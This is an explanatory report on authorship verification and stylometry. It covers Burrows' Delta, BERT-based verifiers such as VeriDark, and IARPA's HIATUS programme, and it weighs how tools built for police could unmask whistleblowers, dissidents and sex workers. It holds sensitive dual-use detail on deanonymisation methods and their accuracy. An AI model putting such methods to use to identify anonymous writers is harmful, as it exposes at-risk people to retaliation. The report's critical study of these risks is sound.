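# How authorship verification built for law enforcement could expose whistleblowers, dissidents and other people who need anonymity

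## What is authorship verification, and how does it work?

Authorship verification is the task of deciding, from writing alone, whether the same person wrote two texts. It belongs to stylometry, the measurement of writing style through features such as word choice, punctuation and sentence structure. Literary scholars apply it to disputed books, universities use it to detect plagiarism, and police forces want to use it to identify criminals who write under pseudonyms. Police use is contested because a tool that can identify a drug seller from forum posts can also identify a whistleblower from a memo.

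The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, essays written in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed US constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written twelve of them. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace assigned all twelve to Madison by comparing rates of common words. According to Juola (2020), in *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics*, the most revealing word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

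### From one suspect to a list

Suppose a newspaper prints an anonymous memo about a failed safety test at an engineering company. The company suspects one engineer and has her old emails. To test whether she wrote the memo, the company could use authorship verification, which takes two bodies of text and returns a yes, a no or a score. Her emails are the reference texts, meaning writing whose author is known.

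The company may instead have no suspect, only a list of the forty people who could open the test results. Picking the author from that list is called authorship attribution, and the forty people are the candidate set. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) distinguishes a closed set, which always contains the true author, from an open set, which may not. A method for open sets must be able to return "none of these". The candidate set in a leak investigation is usually open, since a contractor or a former employee could have written the memo. If the company treats the set as closed, it will always get a suspect, because somebody's emails will always be the nearest match.

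Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, simulated a closed search of this kind, based on a real dispute in which the games company Machine Zone tried to make Glassdoor reveal who had posted a critical review, and lost on appeal. Wang took writing by 17 people, about 6,500 words each, held back one sample to stand in for the review, and compared the rates of small grammatical words. The true author came first with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 by chance, which is enough to head a list of suspects but far from proof.

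Author profiling estimates traits of the writer, such as age, native language or region, without naming anyone. Juola recalls a ransom note that told the family to leave the money on the "devil strip", a term used only around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between pavement and road. A profile like that can narrow the candidates to a handful of people.

Verification concerns a single pair, but Halvani and Titze (2026) point out in *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos* that any attribution problem breaks down into a series of verifications. The company can compare the memo with each of the forty mailboxes in turn and rank the scores, so a promise that a tool "only verifies" doesn't protect the people on the list. Verification tools also work on people whose writing wasn't in the training data, so a new suspect requires no new model.

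### Counting small words

The older methods rely on function words such as "of", "but" and "the", which have a grammatical role but little meaning. In Juola's example, a writer can place a fork "to the left", "on the left" or "at the left" of the plate without changing the meaning, and readers may not notice which version they saw. Writers seem to make such choices largely without thinking, and they make them whatever the subject. More obvious measures, such as average sentence length, can fail completely to tell writers apart. Laramée (2018) notes that Madison's sentences averaged 34.59 words and Hamilton's 34.55.

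One standard method is Burrows' Delta, which Savoy (2026), in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, sets out in detail. The analyst counts how often each of the commonest words, typically 50 to 500 of them, occurs in each text. Each rate then becomes a z-score: the text's rate minus the average rate across all the texts, divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual spread around that average. Without this step the very frequent words would drown out the rest. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, Q and A, over m features:

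$$\Delta(Q,A)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|z_i(Q)-z_i(A)\right|$$

Here is an invented example with three features, one of them a punctuation mark. The rates are per thousand words.

| Feature | Staff average | Standard deviation | Memo | Engineer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 28 | 4 | 34 | 32 | 26 |
| "but" | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Semicolons | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

The memo's z-scores are 1.5, −1.5 and 2.0, and the engineer's are 1.0, −1.0 and 1.0. The gaps between them are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so Delta is 0.67. For the colleague, the gaps are 2.0, 2.0 and 2.5, so Delta is 2.17.

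The engineer is nearer, which answers the attribution question if she and the colleague are the only candidates, but it does not settle verification. Delta has no upper limit and tends to grow as the analyst adds features, so no fixed value means "same author". One solution is to add impostors, which are texts by other people, for comparison. Savoy used this approach to test whether one person wrote both the Gospel of Luke and the Acts of the Apostles. The program draws half of the features at random and checks whether two passages resemble each other more than they resemble their closest impostors. It does this a thousand times, and the pair's score is the share of draws in which they do. Savoy counted an average score above 80% as common authorship, and Luke and Acts exceeded that threshold. Savoy suggests that a more cautious version could treat anything between 50% and 80% as "don't know".

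Three features would be far too few in practice. Savoy tested single words in two Charles Dickens novels, *Oliver Twist* and *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and found that the frequencies of "I", "is", "the" and "was" all differed significantly, which would wrongly suggest that the novels had different authors.

The same arithmetic works on character n-grams, which are overlapping strings of a few letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The phrase "we give thanks" yields "we g", "e gi", " giv" and so on. These strings capture spelling, word endings and punctuation, and they often perform very well. They are harder to explain to a judge, who may reasonably ask why frequent use of "ui" is evidence of who wrote a text.

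### Language models as verifiers

A neural model learns features from examples instead of relying on people to choose them. Developers collect thousands of text pairs labeled "same author" or "different authors" and train a language model to predict the labels. *VeriDark* (Manolache, Brad and colleagues, 2022) did this with posts from dark web forums and BERT, an early language model from Google. The model received both texts together, with a separator between them, and returned the probability that they had the same author. It took in only about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each text at a time, so the team split longer texts into chunks, ran the model on successive pairs of chunks and averaged the probabilities.

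A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the memo and the emails score 0.8, the system attributes the memo to the engineer at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. In *GerAV*, a benchmark of German social media posts, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several of their methods by maximising the sum of the share of same-author pairs recognised and the share of different-author pairs rejected. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it gives a percentage point of false matches the same weight as a percentage point of missed ones, which is hard to defend when a false match could get someone fired or arrested.

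### Measuring the errors

In one experiment, Halvani and Titze used transcripts of German do-it-yourself videos, with the topical words replaced by placeholders. They arranged the transcripts in 60 pairs, 30 by the same speaker and 30 by different speakers. COAV, a simple method that relies on character sequences, recognised 24 of the 30 same-speaker pairs and wrongly matched one of the 30 different-speaker pairs.

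Its recall, the share of true matches it found, was 24 out of 30, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of different-author pairs it wrongly matched, was 1 out of 30, or about 3%. Its precision, the share of its matches that were correct, was 24 out of 25, or 96%. Another method, CSS, found 29 of the 30 true matches (97% recall) but also matched 19 of the 30 different-author pairs (a 63% false positive rate), so its precision was only 60%.

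Researchers often also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores above a randomly chosen different-author pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. CSS had an AUROC of 0.82 despite its 19 false matches, because it ranked the pairs fairly well but its threshold was in the wrong place. A high AUROC therefore does not show how many innocent people a tool will match at the threshold in use. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the base rate, meaning how common true matches are among all the comparisons, and real searches rarely have the even split of this experiment.

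Which kind of method works better depends heavily on the data. In the video experiments, no method built on a neural language model got more than 75% of pairs right, while COAV reached 88%. In the GerAV tests, however, Google's Gemma 3 model, with further training on German posts, averaged 0.83 on F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), against 0.74 for the best of the established methods. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference, since Halvani and Titze had 40 training pairs per subject and GerAV has tens of thousands. Consistent with this, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) found in *When Writing Style Drifts* that a newer Gemma model lost its consistent lead over the simpler methods once they cut their training sets to a few thousand pairs and standardised text length.

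### When topic passes for style

The memo discusses the failed test, and the engineer's emails may well discuss it too. A verifier that picks up the shared subject will give the pair a high score even if someone else wrote the memo. Researchers call this topic confusion.

A model can score well on authorship verification tests by relying on topic. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) deliberately handicapped a model by masking the most frequent words in fan fiction, which left mostly content words, and testing it on stories from fictional worlds that were absent from its training data. Its AUROC was still 0.95, against 0.96 for a character-based method that had the whole text, although its F1 was clearly lower (0.83 against 0.92). Some of this may reflect real habits of vocabulary, but the researchers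 attribute part of such results to topic leakage, because worlds with different labels often share content, as *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie* do.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a similar check on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using 34 recent papers on language processing. When the model was given only a paper's title and abstract and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, it named a co-author 53% of the time. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it did so 76% of the time. Style may account for some of the gap, but a full paper also contains far more subject matter than its abstract.

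Someone who only wants to name a leaker has no reason to ignore a text's topic, because it is useful evidence. But relying on topic endangers the other people under suspicion, since false matches will tend to fall on those who know the subject best. Some of the wrong matches that Manolache and colleagues inspected paired posts by different people who mentioned the same drugs or liked to use strings of exclamation marks. In the engineering company, a similar false match could fall on anyone who worked on the test.

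Researchers have partial remedies. One is to train and test on same-author pairs that deal with different subjects. This makes the task harder, and F1 in the GerAV tests averaged 0.06 lower on such pairs. Another is to mask topical words, as Halvani and Titze did. On videos about finance, masking raised the accuracy of one method, LambdaG, from 63% to 87%, so the topical words had been causing errors. Neither remedy separates style from topic completely. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which models an author's style from about 50 documents, acknowledges that its models may still partly encode topic, and they perform worse on online communities outside the training data.

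People also write differently in a memo than in a quick email, and their style changes over the years. In the style-drift experiments, F1 on online reviews fell from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. Because style changes this much, "linguistic fingerprint" is a misleading phrase, and the age of the engineer's emails affects how strong they are as evidence.

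### What Tor hides

Tor is a network that hides a user's internet address by passing traffic through several relays, so that a website receives the address of the last relay instead of the user's. The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only through software such as Tor. Criminal markets operate there, and journalists, whistleblowers and people under repressive governments depend on the same protection. If the engineer sends her memo through Tor, the newspaper's server has no record of where she was, but the memo still arrives word for word, including its semicolons. Stylometry needs only the message, as Wang notes, so the route makes no difference. Whonix's *Stylometry*, a documentation page for an operating system designed around Tor, tells users that no operating system disguises their writing style.

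### At-risk users and dual use

An at-risk user is someone who faces retaliation, prosecution or violence if identified, such as a whistleblower, a dissident or a journalist's source. The danger for them is deanonymisation, which means linking an anonymous text or account to a real person. Verification is dual use because the same function serves beneficial and harmful ends. The software compares two texts and returns a score in the same way whether the unknown author sold stolen data or reported a fraud. Manolache and colleagues built their datasets to help law enforcement, but they acknowledge that others could use the resulting methods against journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents.

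Juola describes a political activist who sought asylum based on criticisms of a foreign government that he had published anonymously online. To win protection he needed to show that he had written them, which the government he had criticised would also have wanted to establish.

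## What was built for police and intelligence agencies, and how well does it work?

Police want authorship tools because the hardest part of many online investigations is finding out who is behind an account. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, reported in *Investigative Solutions Center of Excellence* (2023) that less than 1% of cybercrime ends with an arrest and that most of the resources spent on cybercrime go towards finding "the real-world person behind the keyboard". MITRE had a reason to stress the difficulty because it was promoting its own investigative software, but Tor does hide the internet addresses that detectives would otherwise follow.

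Writing is one of the few things dark web users leave behind in quantity, as Manolache and colleagues point out. It is especially useful to investigators after a market closes. Silk Road, a drug market with an estimated 30,000 to 150,000 active customers, shut in 2013 after an FBI operation, and its buyers and sellers soon moved to other sites. Investigators had to work out which of the new accounts belonged to the old sellers. Usernames are poor evidence of identity, since anyone can register a well-known seller's name on a new site.

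### VeriDark

Manolache and colleagues at the cybersecurity company Bitdefender and the University of Bucharest published VeriDark in 2022 to supply training data for this kind of work. Most large verification datasets at the time consisted of fiction, and the best-known collection contained fan fiction averaging about 3,900 words per text. Forum posts are short, careless and full of slang, so a tool that works on stories may fail on them.

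The team took posts from public archives of the forums attached to Silk Road and to Agora, another defunct drug market. It added comments from r/darknetmarkets, a Reddit forum on the open web where people discussed such markets. The three sources yielded about 4.9 million training pairs: 4.2 million from Agora, 615,000 from Silk Road and 106,000 from Reddit. Texts averaged 143 words on Agora, 119 on Silk Road and 84 on Reddit.

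Before making the pairs, the researchers removed duplicates, posts in other languages and anything under 200 characters. They also deleted encryption keys and signatures, which would have identified the author without any analysis of style. In half of the pairs, both texts came from the same account, and in the rest they came from two accounts picked at random. The researchers then put 90% of the authors in the training set, 5% in the test set and the rest in a set for tuning, so no test author had appeared in training.

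Because BERT could take in only 254 tokens of each text at a time, the program trimmed the longer text until both had k chunks and averaged the scores over the successive chunk pairs C:

$$P(\text{same}\mid A,B)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(\text{same}\mid C_i)$$

For example, if three chunk pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the two posts get the average, 0.7. Averaging stops one odd passage from deciding the result, but it matters only for long posts, because the average post in all three sources fits into a single chunk.

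The results depended heavily on the training data. This table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for each combination of training and test texts.

| Training texts | Tested on Agora | Tested on Silk Road | Tested on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | 0.935 | 0.871 | 0.803 |
| Silk Road | 0.883 | 0.910 | 0.818 |
| Reddit | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.836 |
| All three | 0.942 | 0.902 | 0.820 |
| Fan fiction | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.728 |

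A model trained on fan fiction did far worse on forum posts than any model trained on forums, even though its training texts were much longer. A police force that bought a general verifier and ran it on dark web posts could therefore get much weaker results than the vendor got in its tests. But models trained on one forum also worked well on the others. The Reddit model did better on Agora than on Reddit, so the Reddit comments were probably harder to judge, perhaps because they were shorter.

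At the threshold the team used, the models trained and tested on the same source had F1 scores of 0.85 on Agora, 0.82 on Silk Road and 0.75 on Reddit. F1 can make a weak tool look good. When half of the pairs are true matches, a program that answers "same author" every time has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The Reddit score is not much higher than that.

Two features of the data make it hard to apply the scores to an investigation. The different-author pairs were made up of random users, who may have had little in common, while detectives usually compare people who sell the same goods or work in the same place. The team also treated each username as a separate person. Some dark web users run several accounts, and they are the people police would most want to find, but the test would count a correct match between two of their accounts as an error.

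VeriDark is old for the field, and BERT is tiny compared with current language models. It remains a useful example because its data and errors are documented and it was cheap. VeriDark estimates that repeating all of its verification experiments would take about four days on ordinary high-end graphics cards, which a university department, a private company or a small government could afford.

### Recognising people in their ordinary comments

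Verifying that two dark web posts have the same author links one pseudonym to another, which may help to map a market but doesn't identify anyone. Manolache and colleagues also ran a smaller test that came closer to deanonymisation. They found people who had commented both on r/darknetmarkets and on Reddit forums unrelated to the dark web, and selected the ten most active on r/darknetmarkets. They then trained BERT to tell these ten apart by their comments there, using 6,817 comments in total, or about 680 per person.

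The model identified the right user for 84.6% of new comments from the same dark web forum. It was right for 81.2% of the ten users' ordinary Reddit comments, which it had not been trained on, so the change of subject lowered its accuracy by only about three percentage points. People on ordinary forums talk about their home town, job or hobbies, so linking a dark web account to an ordinary one can lead to a name even if the dark web posts contain no personal details.

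In a real search, the author might not be among the ten. To simulate this, the researchers added an "Other" option and mixed in texts by outsiders. Accuracy on the ordinary comments was 80.4% when the outsiders wrote fan fiction and 73.9% when they came from the same dark web forum. The lower figure is more realistic because fan fiction is easy to tell apart from Reddit comments.

The test was still much easier than a real search. It had ten candidates with hundreds of comments from each, and both sets of comments came from one website. The ten people had also used the same username in both places, so they had no reason to write differently in one of them. Someone with a secret account may take more care to do so. But the model judged each comment alone, and an investigator with fifty comments from one unknown account could combine the model's answers.

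The test did not require the ten people to have done anything wrong. The researchers chose them because they commented often, and people can discuss a drug market on Reddit without selling drugs. In their ethics statement, Manolache and colleagues named journalists, whistleblowers, dissidents and "regular people" as possible targets of "ill-intentioned third parties and organizations". They also worried about harm to policing, including the exposure of undercover officers.

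They published anyway, arguing that open benchmarks lead to more robust and explainable methods and that safeguards, such as vetting requests for the data, would limit abuse. The argument for openness has some force, because if the work had stayed inside a police laboratory, outsiders could not have learned how badly a model trained on fan fiction does on forum posts. But safeguards on the data do little to prevent abuse of the method, which works on any large collection of posts with usernames attached.

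### Linking accounts across sites

Researchers had been linking criminal accounts for years before VeriDark. Wang reports that Afroz and colleagues showed in 2014 that stylometry could find "sock puppets", or duplicate accounts run by one person, on underground forums. *A light in the dark web* (2020), by Arabnezhad and colleagues, showed that stylometry could link users of illegal forums to their activity on Reddit, according to Manolache and colleagues. This is a harder task than the ten-author test because it starts from a real dark web forum. The paper's subtitle refers to "real internet identities", but a Reddit account is usually a pseudonym too, and someone would still have to connect it to a person.

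*SYSML* (2021) deals with users who move from one dark web market to another. According to its ethics statement, the markets' own communities had built search services, such as Grams and Recon, that connect the identities of trusted members after a market closes. Some sellers want buyers to recognise them because their reputation is worth money. Stylometry may add little to what is already public about those sellers, and it is useful to police mainly for recognising sellers who want to start again unnoticed.

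Writing style is also only one of several signals. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built a system that compares two accounts' profiles, phrases, and associated people and topics, then combines the results into a probability that one person runs both. The phrase comparison relies more on copying than on style, because sellers often paste the same wording, such as "fun in the sun", into many advertisements. The laboratory tested the system on Twitter and Instagram data and on dark web forums, where people had matched the accounts by hand, and called the results promising. Combining signals may make the score more accurate, but it also makes it hard to tell how much the writing contributed.

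The most extensive recent work on trafficking is Saxena's (2026) doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*. Using advertisements from seven dark web markets, Saxena found that models of the same general type as BERT beat traditional stylometry at recognising known sellers and at linking the advertisements of new ones. Saxena then turned to escort advertisements, where traffickers may sell several people under different names, and labelled sellers by phone number, counting two advertisements with the same number as the work of one seller. A later dataset added the photographs in advertisements from seven US cities, so that a model could compare images as well as text.

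A shared phone number is a reasonable sign that one person or business placed both advertisements, but it is not a sign of trafficking. The same links would expose sex workers who advertise for themselves, some of whom have good reasons to keep their work separate from their legal names. Saxena wrote that errors could lead to wrongful accusations, and proposed a questionnaire for developers and investigators about privacy, fairness and explanation. The thesis says the tools "can potentially help" police, but leaves deployment and practical testing to future work.

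Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that authorship models still struggle to match writing across genres. In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) list digital forensics and account linking among the uses of these models, and argue that older benchmarks cover too few languages, genres and text lengths to show whether a model will work elsewhere. They tested 47 neural models on a much broader collection. Kiefer and colleagues compared people's forum posts, reviews and stories from a German fan fiction site. For pairs of texts from different genres, F1 reached at most 0.77. A program that always answered yes would have scored 0.67, because half of the pairs were true matches. The researchers found no measurable drop in performance for texts from 2023 to 2025, so the spread of AI writing assistants had not yet erased people's writing habits in that community.

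### The HIATUS programme

The largest public effort to build such tools for a government is HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced its launch in *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022). IARPA's fact sheet *HIATUS* (2024) lists the main contractors as the universities of Pennsylvania and Southern California, the research institute SRI International, and the companies Charles River Analytics, Leidos and Raytheon BBN. The plan was for 45 months of work, from late 2022 to the middle of 2026.

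According to IARPA's call for proposals, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), intelligence agencies want the programme to help them trace organised disinformation, fight human trafficking, identify counterintelligence risks and protect people whose writing, if attributed, "could place them in personal danger". The last two aims can conflict. Counterintelligence includes searching for foreign spies, but it can also include searching for an employee who gave a document to a newspaper, and that employee may be one of the people in danger.

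Every contractor had to work on three tasks:

- **Representing style.** The software turns each document into a point on a kind of map, where texts by one person should lie close together whatever their subject. If it worked perfectly, the engineer's safety memo and her restaurant reviews would be neighbours.
- **Attribution.** Given one or more texts by an unknown person, the software searches a large collection and scores every document for the likelihood that the same person wrote it. The author may not be in the collection at all.
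- **Privacy.** The software rewrites a text so that attribution fails, while keeping the meaning and making sure that the result reads naturally. Several rewritten texts by one person should still look like the work of a single author, because a sudden change of style between messages would be suspicious.

IARPA made these tasks a contest. One team's privacy software rewrites documents, and another team's attribution software tries to match them. Independent testers then measure how much the rewriting reduced the matches, using documents the contractors have never seen. Timothy McKinnon, the programme manager, said in IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022) that competition would "quickly drive development on both sides".

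That helps people who need anonymity only if they get the privacy software. Attribution software trained against the best available disguises should also be better at identifying a dissident who rewrites their text without that software. Research on the two kinds of software overlaps. *Keep It Private* (2024), a paper on rewriting online posts to hide their authors, acknowledges the same IARPA contract number as *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a paper on identifying authors.

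The programme also required explanations. IARPA wanted software that could show an ordinary analyst which habits of language connected two texts. IARPA considered neural models too complex for a person to check, manual analysis too slow, and older statistical methods too dependent on large samples and on features chosen in advance. One proposed test was to give people only the explanations for the top-ranked documents, without the scores, and see whether they could rank the documents correctly. An explanation that passed would help an analyst reject a false match, but a fluent, wrong explanation could make a false match more convincing.

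### Targets and results

IARPA set each target for attribution as a pair of numbers, a recall to reach and a false positive rate to stay within.

| Length of text | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (over 700 words) | 85% found, 10% wrongly accepted | 85% found, 5% wrongly accepted | 90% found, 1% wrongly accepted |
| Medium (about 100–200 words) | No target | 85% found, 10% wrongly accepted | 85% found, 5% wrongly accepted |
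| Short (about 20–30 words) | No target | No target | 85% found, 10% wrongly accepted |

Later phases also added languages that the contractors didn't know in advance. The privacy goal was to cut the performance of rival attribution systems by 20% in the first phase and 70% in the last. IARPA chose these goals partly for their difficulty, and McKinnon said there was no guarantee of meeting them. Even software that met the goals would make many errors in a large search. At a 10% false positive rate, it would wrongly accept about 1,000 of 10,000 documents by other people.

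The clearest public results come from the contractors' papers, which use the research data IARPA released, not the hidden test data. *Separating Style from Substance* (Fincke and Boschee, 2024) describes how IARPA made the English set. The agency collected large numbers of documents from websites, such as reviews from a board game forum, and had writers produce similar texts under supervision. Each writer worked in more than one genre, so the testers knew for certain that the same person had written, for example, a set of instructions and a news report.

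Agarwal and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, built a two-stage search system for this data. First, a language model converts every document into a list of numbers, and the program selects the 100 documents whose numbers are closest to those of the anonymous text. Then a slower model processes the anonymous text together with each of the 100 and reorders them. To make both models rely on style, the researchers trained them on the least similar documents by each person. The first stage's training set contained two texts from each of about 198,000 authors.

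Training the second stage can easily go wrong. In one version, the wrong answers used for training all resembled the anonymous text in subject, while the right answers were always about something else. The model therefore learned to reject any document on the same subject, which made the whole system worse than it was without a second stage. The researchers fixed this by mixing in random documents and others that resembled the right answer.

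This table shows how often a text by the right author appeared in the top eight results. The median document had 581 words in the long set and 206 in the medium set.

| System | Long texts | Medium texts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LUAR (2021) | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| SADIRI, by Fincke and Boschee (2024) | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| SADIRI-v2, by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) | 48.3% | 68.4% |

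These are good results for such a difficult task. There were tens of thousands of candidates, and the matching text always had a different genre and subject. In one example, the anonymous text explains how to make a curtain tie-back, and the matching text is a report on the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. Keyword search failed, which confirms that shared vocabulary gave little help. Most of the improvement over SADIRI came from larger language models. On long texts, the first stage alone scored 27.5% with a model of 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 42.1% with one of 12 billion. The team had no hardware for anything larger, so the best achievable results may be well above these figures.

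They still fall short of IARPA's first-phase target for long texts, which was to rank the right author in the top eight 85% of the time. The comparison is only approximate, because the hidden tests use other documents and may include up to three texts by the unknown author. The research task is also easier in that the collection always contains at least one text by the right person. Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure how often their system would wrongly identify someone when the real author was absent.

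A ranking too weak to identify a person can still help an agency. The first stage put another text by the same author among the top 100 results for about 85% of the long texts. An investigator who also knew the writer's country or employer might narrow those 100 documents to one person. The same method would help someone looking for a whistleblower, because that search usually starts with a much shorter list.

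### Who has the software

IARPA normally leaves it to others to put its inventions into service, and Defense One (2022) reported that about 70% of its completed research passes to other parts of the government. The US General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, lists HIATUS on *Experiments*, a page about identity research. Agencies and their contractors can get the attribution and privacy software, the data and the supporting programs at no cost, and "several Government agencies" have already received some of them. The page mentions intelligence and law enforcement needs, including online fraud, and invites agencies to propose new uses.

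The free offer extends to the agencies' private contractors but not to journalists or human rights groups, who would have the most obvious use for the privacy software. IARPA says researchers can ask for the development data, and the contractors have published many of their methods. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026), which HIATUS partly funded, continues that research.

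### Evidence from real investigations

Researchers most often cite the case of the Unabomber, an American who mailed bombs to people involved in modern technology. Wang calls it the most renowned example of forensic stylometry, and Agarwal and colleagues also mention it as a case that authorship analysis helped to resolve. But it bears little resemblance to a search through thousands of accounts, because investigators had one suspect and plenty of text to compare. After newspapers published the bomber's long manifesto in 1995, his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and investigators compared the manifesto with letters the family had kept.

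As far as public accounts show, recent dark web operations have depended on evidence other than authorship analysis. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign by Europol and police in 14 countries that ran from May 2025 to October 2026. The targets included people who had traded on five markets that were already offline, a situation in which linking old accounts to new ones should help. Zorz credits Europol's analysts with tracing payments on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transactions, and doesn't mention authorship analysis.

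Police also traced payments in a June 2026 case, in which Norway and seven other countries arrested 28 men suspected of paying for access to child abuse forums on the dark web. Clubic's *La police affirme avoir trouvé comment remonter des paiements en Monero* (2026) attributes the arrests to a Norwegian method for tracing payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. The method gave investigators a way to find these suspects without comparing anyone's writing, but it works only when someone pays for something.

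Police may still use stylometry. They have good reason to keep quiet about it, since suspects could defeat the method by changing how they write. A match may also serve only as a tip. If detectives then build the case on payments, parcels or seized computers, the match may never appear in court or in a press release. Such tips could be valuable, but nobody outside the investigation can check them, including anyone who came under suspicion because of a false match.

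The published research can't show how well the software works in investigations, because it measures performance only on test collections. An agency could find out by recording how many matches its software produced, how many of them other evidence confirmed, and how many people the agency investigated and cleared. The General Services Administration gives no such figures for HIATUS. It also doesn't name the agencies that received the software or describe a case in which the software helped.

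## How could the same tools find a whistleblower or dissident, and has anyone tried?

Authorship tools work for anyone who has an anonymous text, some possible authors and samples of their writing. A police force may have these for a drug seller, and an employer may have them for everyone on its payroll. According to Wang, traditional methods need an anonymous text that has a single author, is at least several hundred words long and hasn't been heavily edited, along with several thousand words of similar writing from each candidate. Newer language models can work with much less, but these conditions are still a good guide to who is most exposed.

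Stylometry threatens people who write the memo, review, blog post or covering letter themselves. Many leakers are not exposed to it, because a whistleblower who copies an official report or talks to a journalist by phone provides no prose of their own to compare. Leak hunters also have other methods. In November 2026 a senior US Justice Department official threatened the department's political appointees with lie detector tests to find a suspected leaker, according to Raw Story's *Trump appointees face 'highly unusual' threat as DOJ hunts for a leaker* (2026).

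### Four kinds of searcher

| Searcher | Candidate set | Reference texts | What the searcher lacks | What the person named may face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer | Staff who knew the leaked facts | Emails, memos and reports on its own computers | Writing by outsiders, such as former contractors | Dismissal or a lawsuit |
| A state | Known critics, journalists and exiles | Articles and posts they signed | Writing by people who have never criticised it openly | Arrest, prison or violence |
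| A private group | Almost anyone | Public posts, many of them under other pseudonyms | A list of suspects and the power to demand records | Public exposure, harassment or loss of a job |
| An agency screening a forum | Every account on the forum | Every account's posts, and perhaps signed writing from elsewhere | Any reason to suspect most of the people | An investigation, or a lasting link between a pseudonym and a name |

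The employer has the easiest task, mainly because its list of candidates is so short. Suppose a poor tool can only place the true author somewhere in the top tenth of a ranking. In the engineering company, where forty people could open the test results, that leaves four names, and the company can check which of them opened the file that week. On a forum with 100,000 accounts, it leaves 10,000. Wang cites one study that identified the right author more than 90% of the time among 50 candidates, and another that did so 25% of the time among 100,000. The studies used different methods and texts, so the length of the list doesn't explain the whole difference.

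An employer also has unusually good reference texts. Machine Zone, a games company, tried to unmask a Glassdoor reviewer but could not get the reviewer's details from Glassdoor. Wang points out that the review was public, long enough to analyse and apparently unedited, since "a total value 3 billion dollars" is missing an "of". The company would have had its employees' reports and emails on its own computers. Wang considers the reviewer lucky that Machine Zone didn't use stylometry, because the court's ruling protected only Glassdoor's records.

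Machine Zone was suing the reviewer for breach of contract, and other people whose employers identify them are likely to face similar suits. Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Who Wrote This?*, give the example of someone posting a company's trade secrets online. Several people knew the secrets, but one had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company intends to sue him if he turns out to be the source. Whistleblower law may protect some employees, but a company can make someone's working life miserable long before a court rules.

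A state looking for an anonymous critic can begin with the critics it already knows. Many dissidents published under their own names before it became too dangerous, so old newspapers may supply the reference texts. But someone who has never published anything won't be on the list of suspects, and a tool that must choose from the list will then pick somebody else. A state can also act on much weaker evidence than a fair court would accept. A doubtful match may be enough reason to seize a suspect's phone, which may contain the proof. Wang warns that governments and rich organisations could secretly identify people in this way, often without any oversight.

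Private groups usually can't seize phones or read staff emails, and they may have no suspects, so they depend on what people have published. In a 2013 survey that Wang cites, 38% of 792 American adults said things they had written under their own names were online. A group that already has a name in mind needs much less material. In 2013 an anonymous Twitter user suggested that J.K. Rowling was the real author of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by the supposed newcomer Robert Galbraith. A British newspaper asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist who specialises in authorship, to compare it with novels by Rowling and three other writers. Rowling was the most consistent match across four kinds of feature, which made the tip credible enough to act on, and the next day she admitted writing the book.

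The QAnon case had a longer list of public suspects. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Who is behind QAnon?*, two teams of forensic linguists concluded that one of the first online commentators to promote the conspiracy theory's anonymous messages had also played the lead role in writing them. Neither Rowling nor the writer of the QAnon messages was a whistleblower or a dissident, but the analysts didn't need police powers to examine their writing.

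### Why screening a forum affects everyone on it

An agency that screens a forum may start without a suspect. It looks for matches by comparing every account with every other account, or with signed writing from elsewhere. A forum with 10,000 accounts has almost 50 million possible pairs. The software has to process all of them to find the few that interest the agency, so it compares the writing of a person who joined to ask how Tor works in the same way as a drug seller's.

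Users of privacy tools are particularly likely to be screened, because agencies have the most reason to look in places where people hide their identities. A forum about anonymity may attract criminals, but also security researchers, reporters and people hiding from a violent partner. Some of them keep two accounts separate for their own safety. Linking those accounts can harm them even if the match is correct and they have done nothing illegal, so better accuracy would not solve the problem.

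### The search for "Anonymous"

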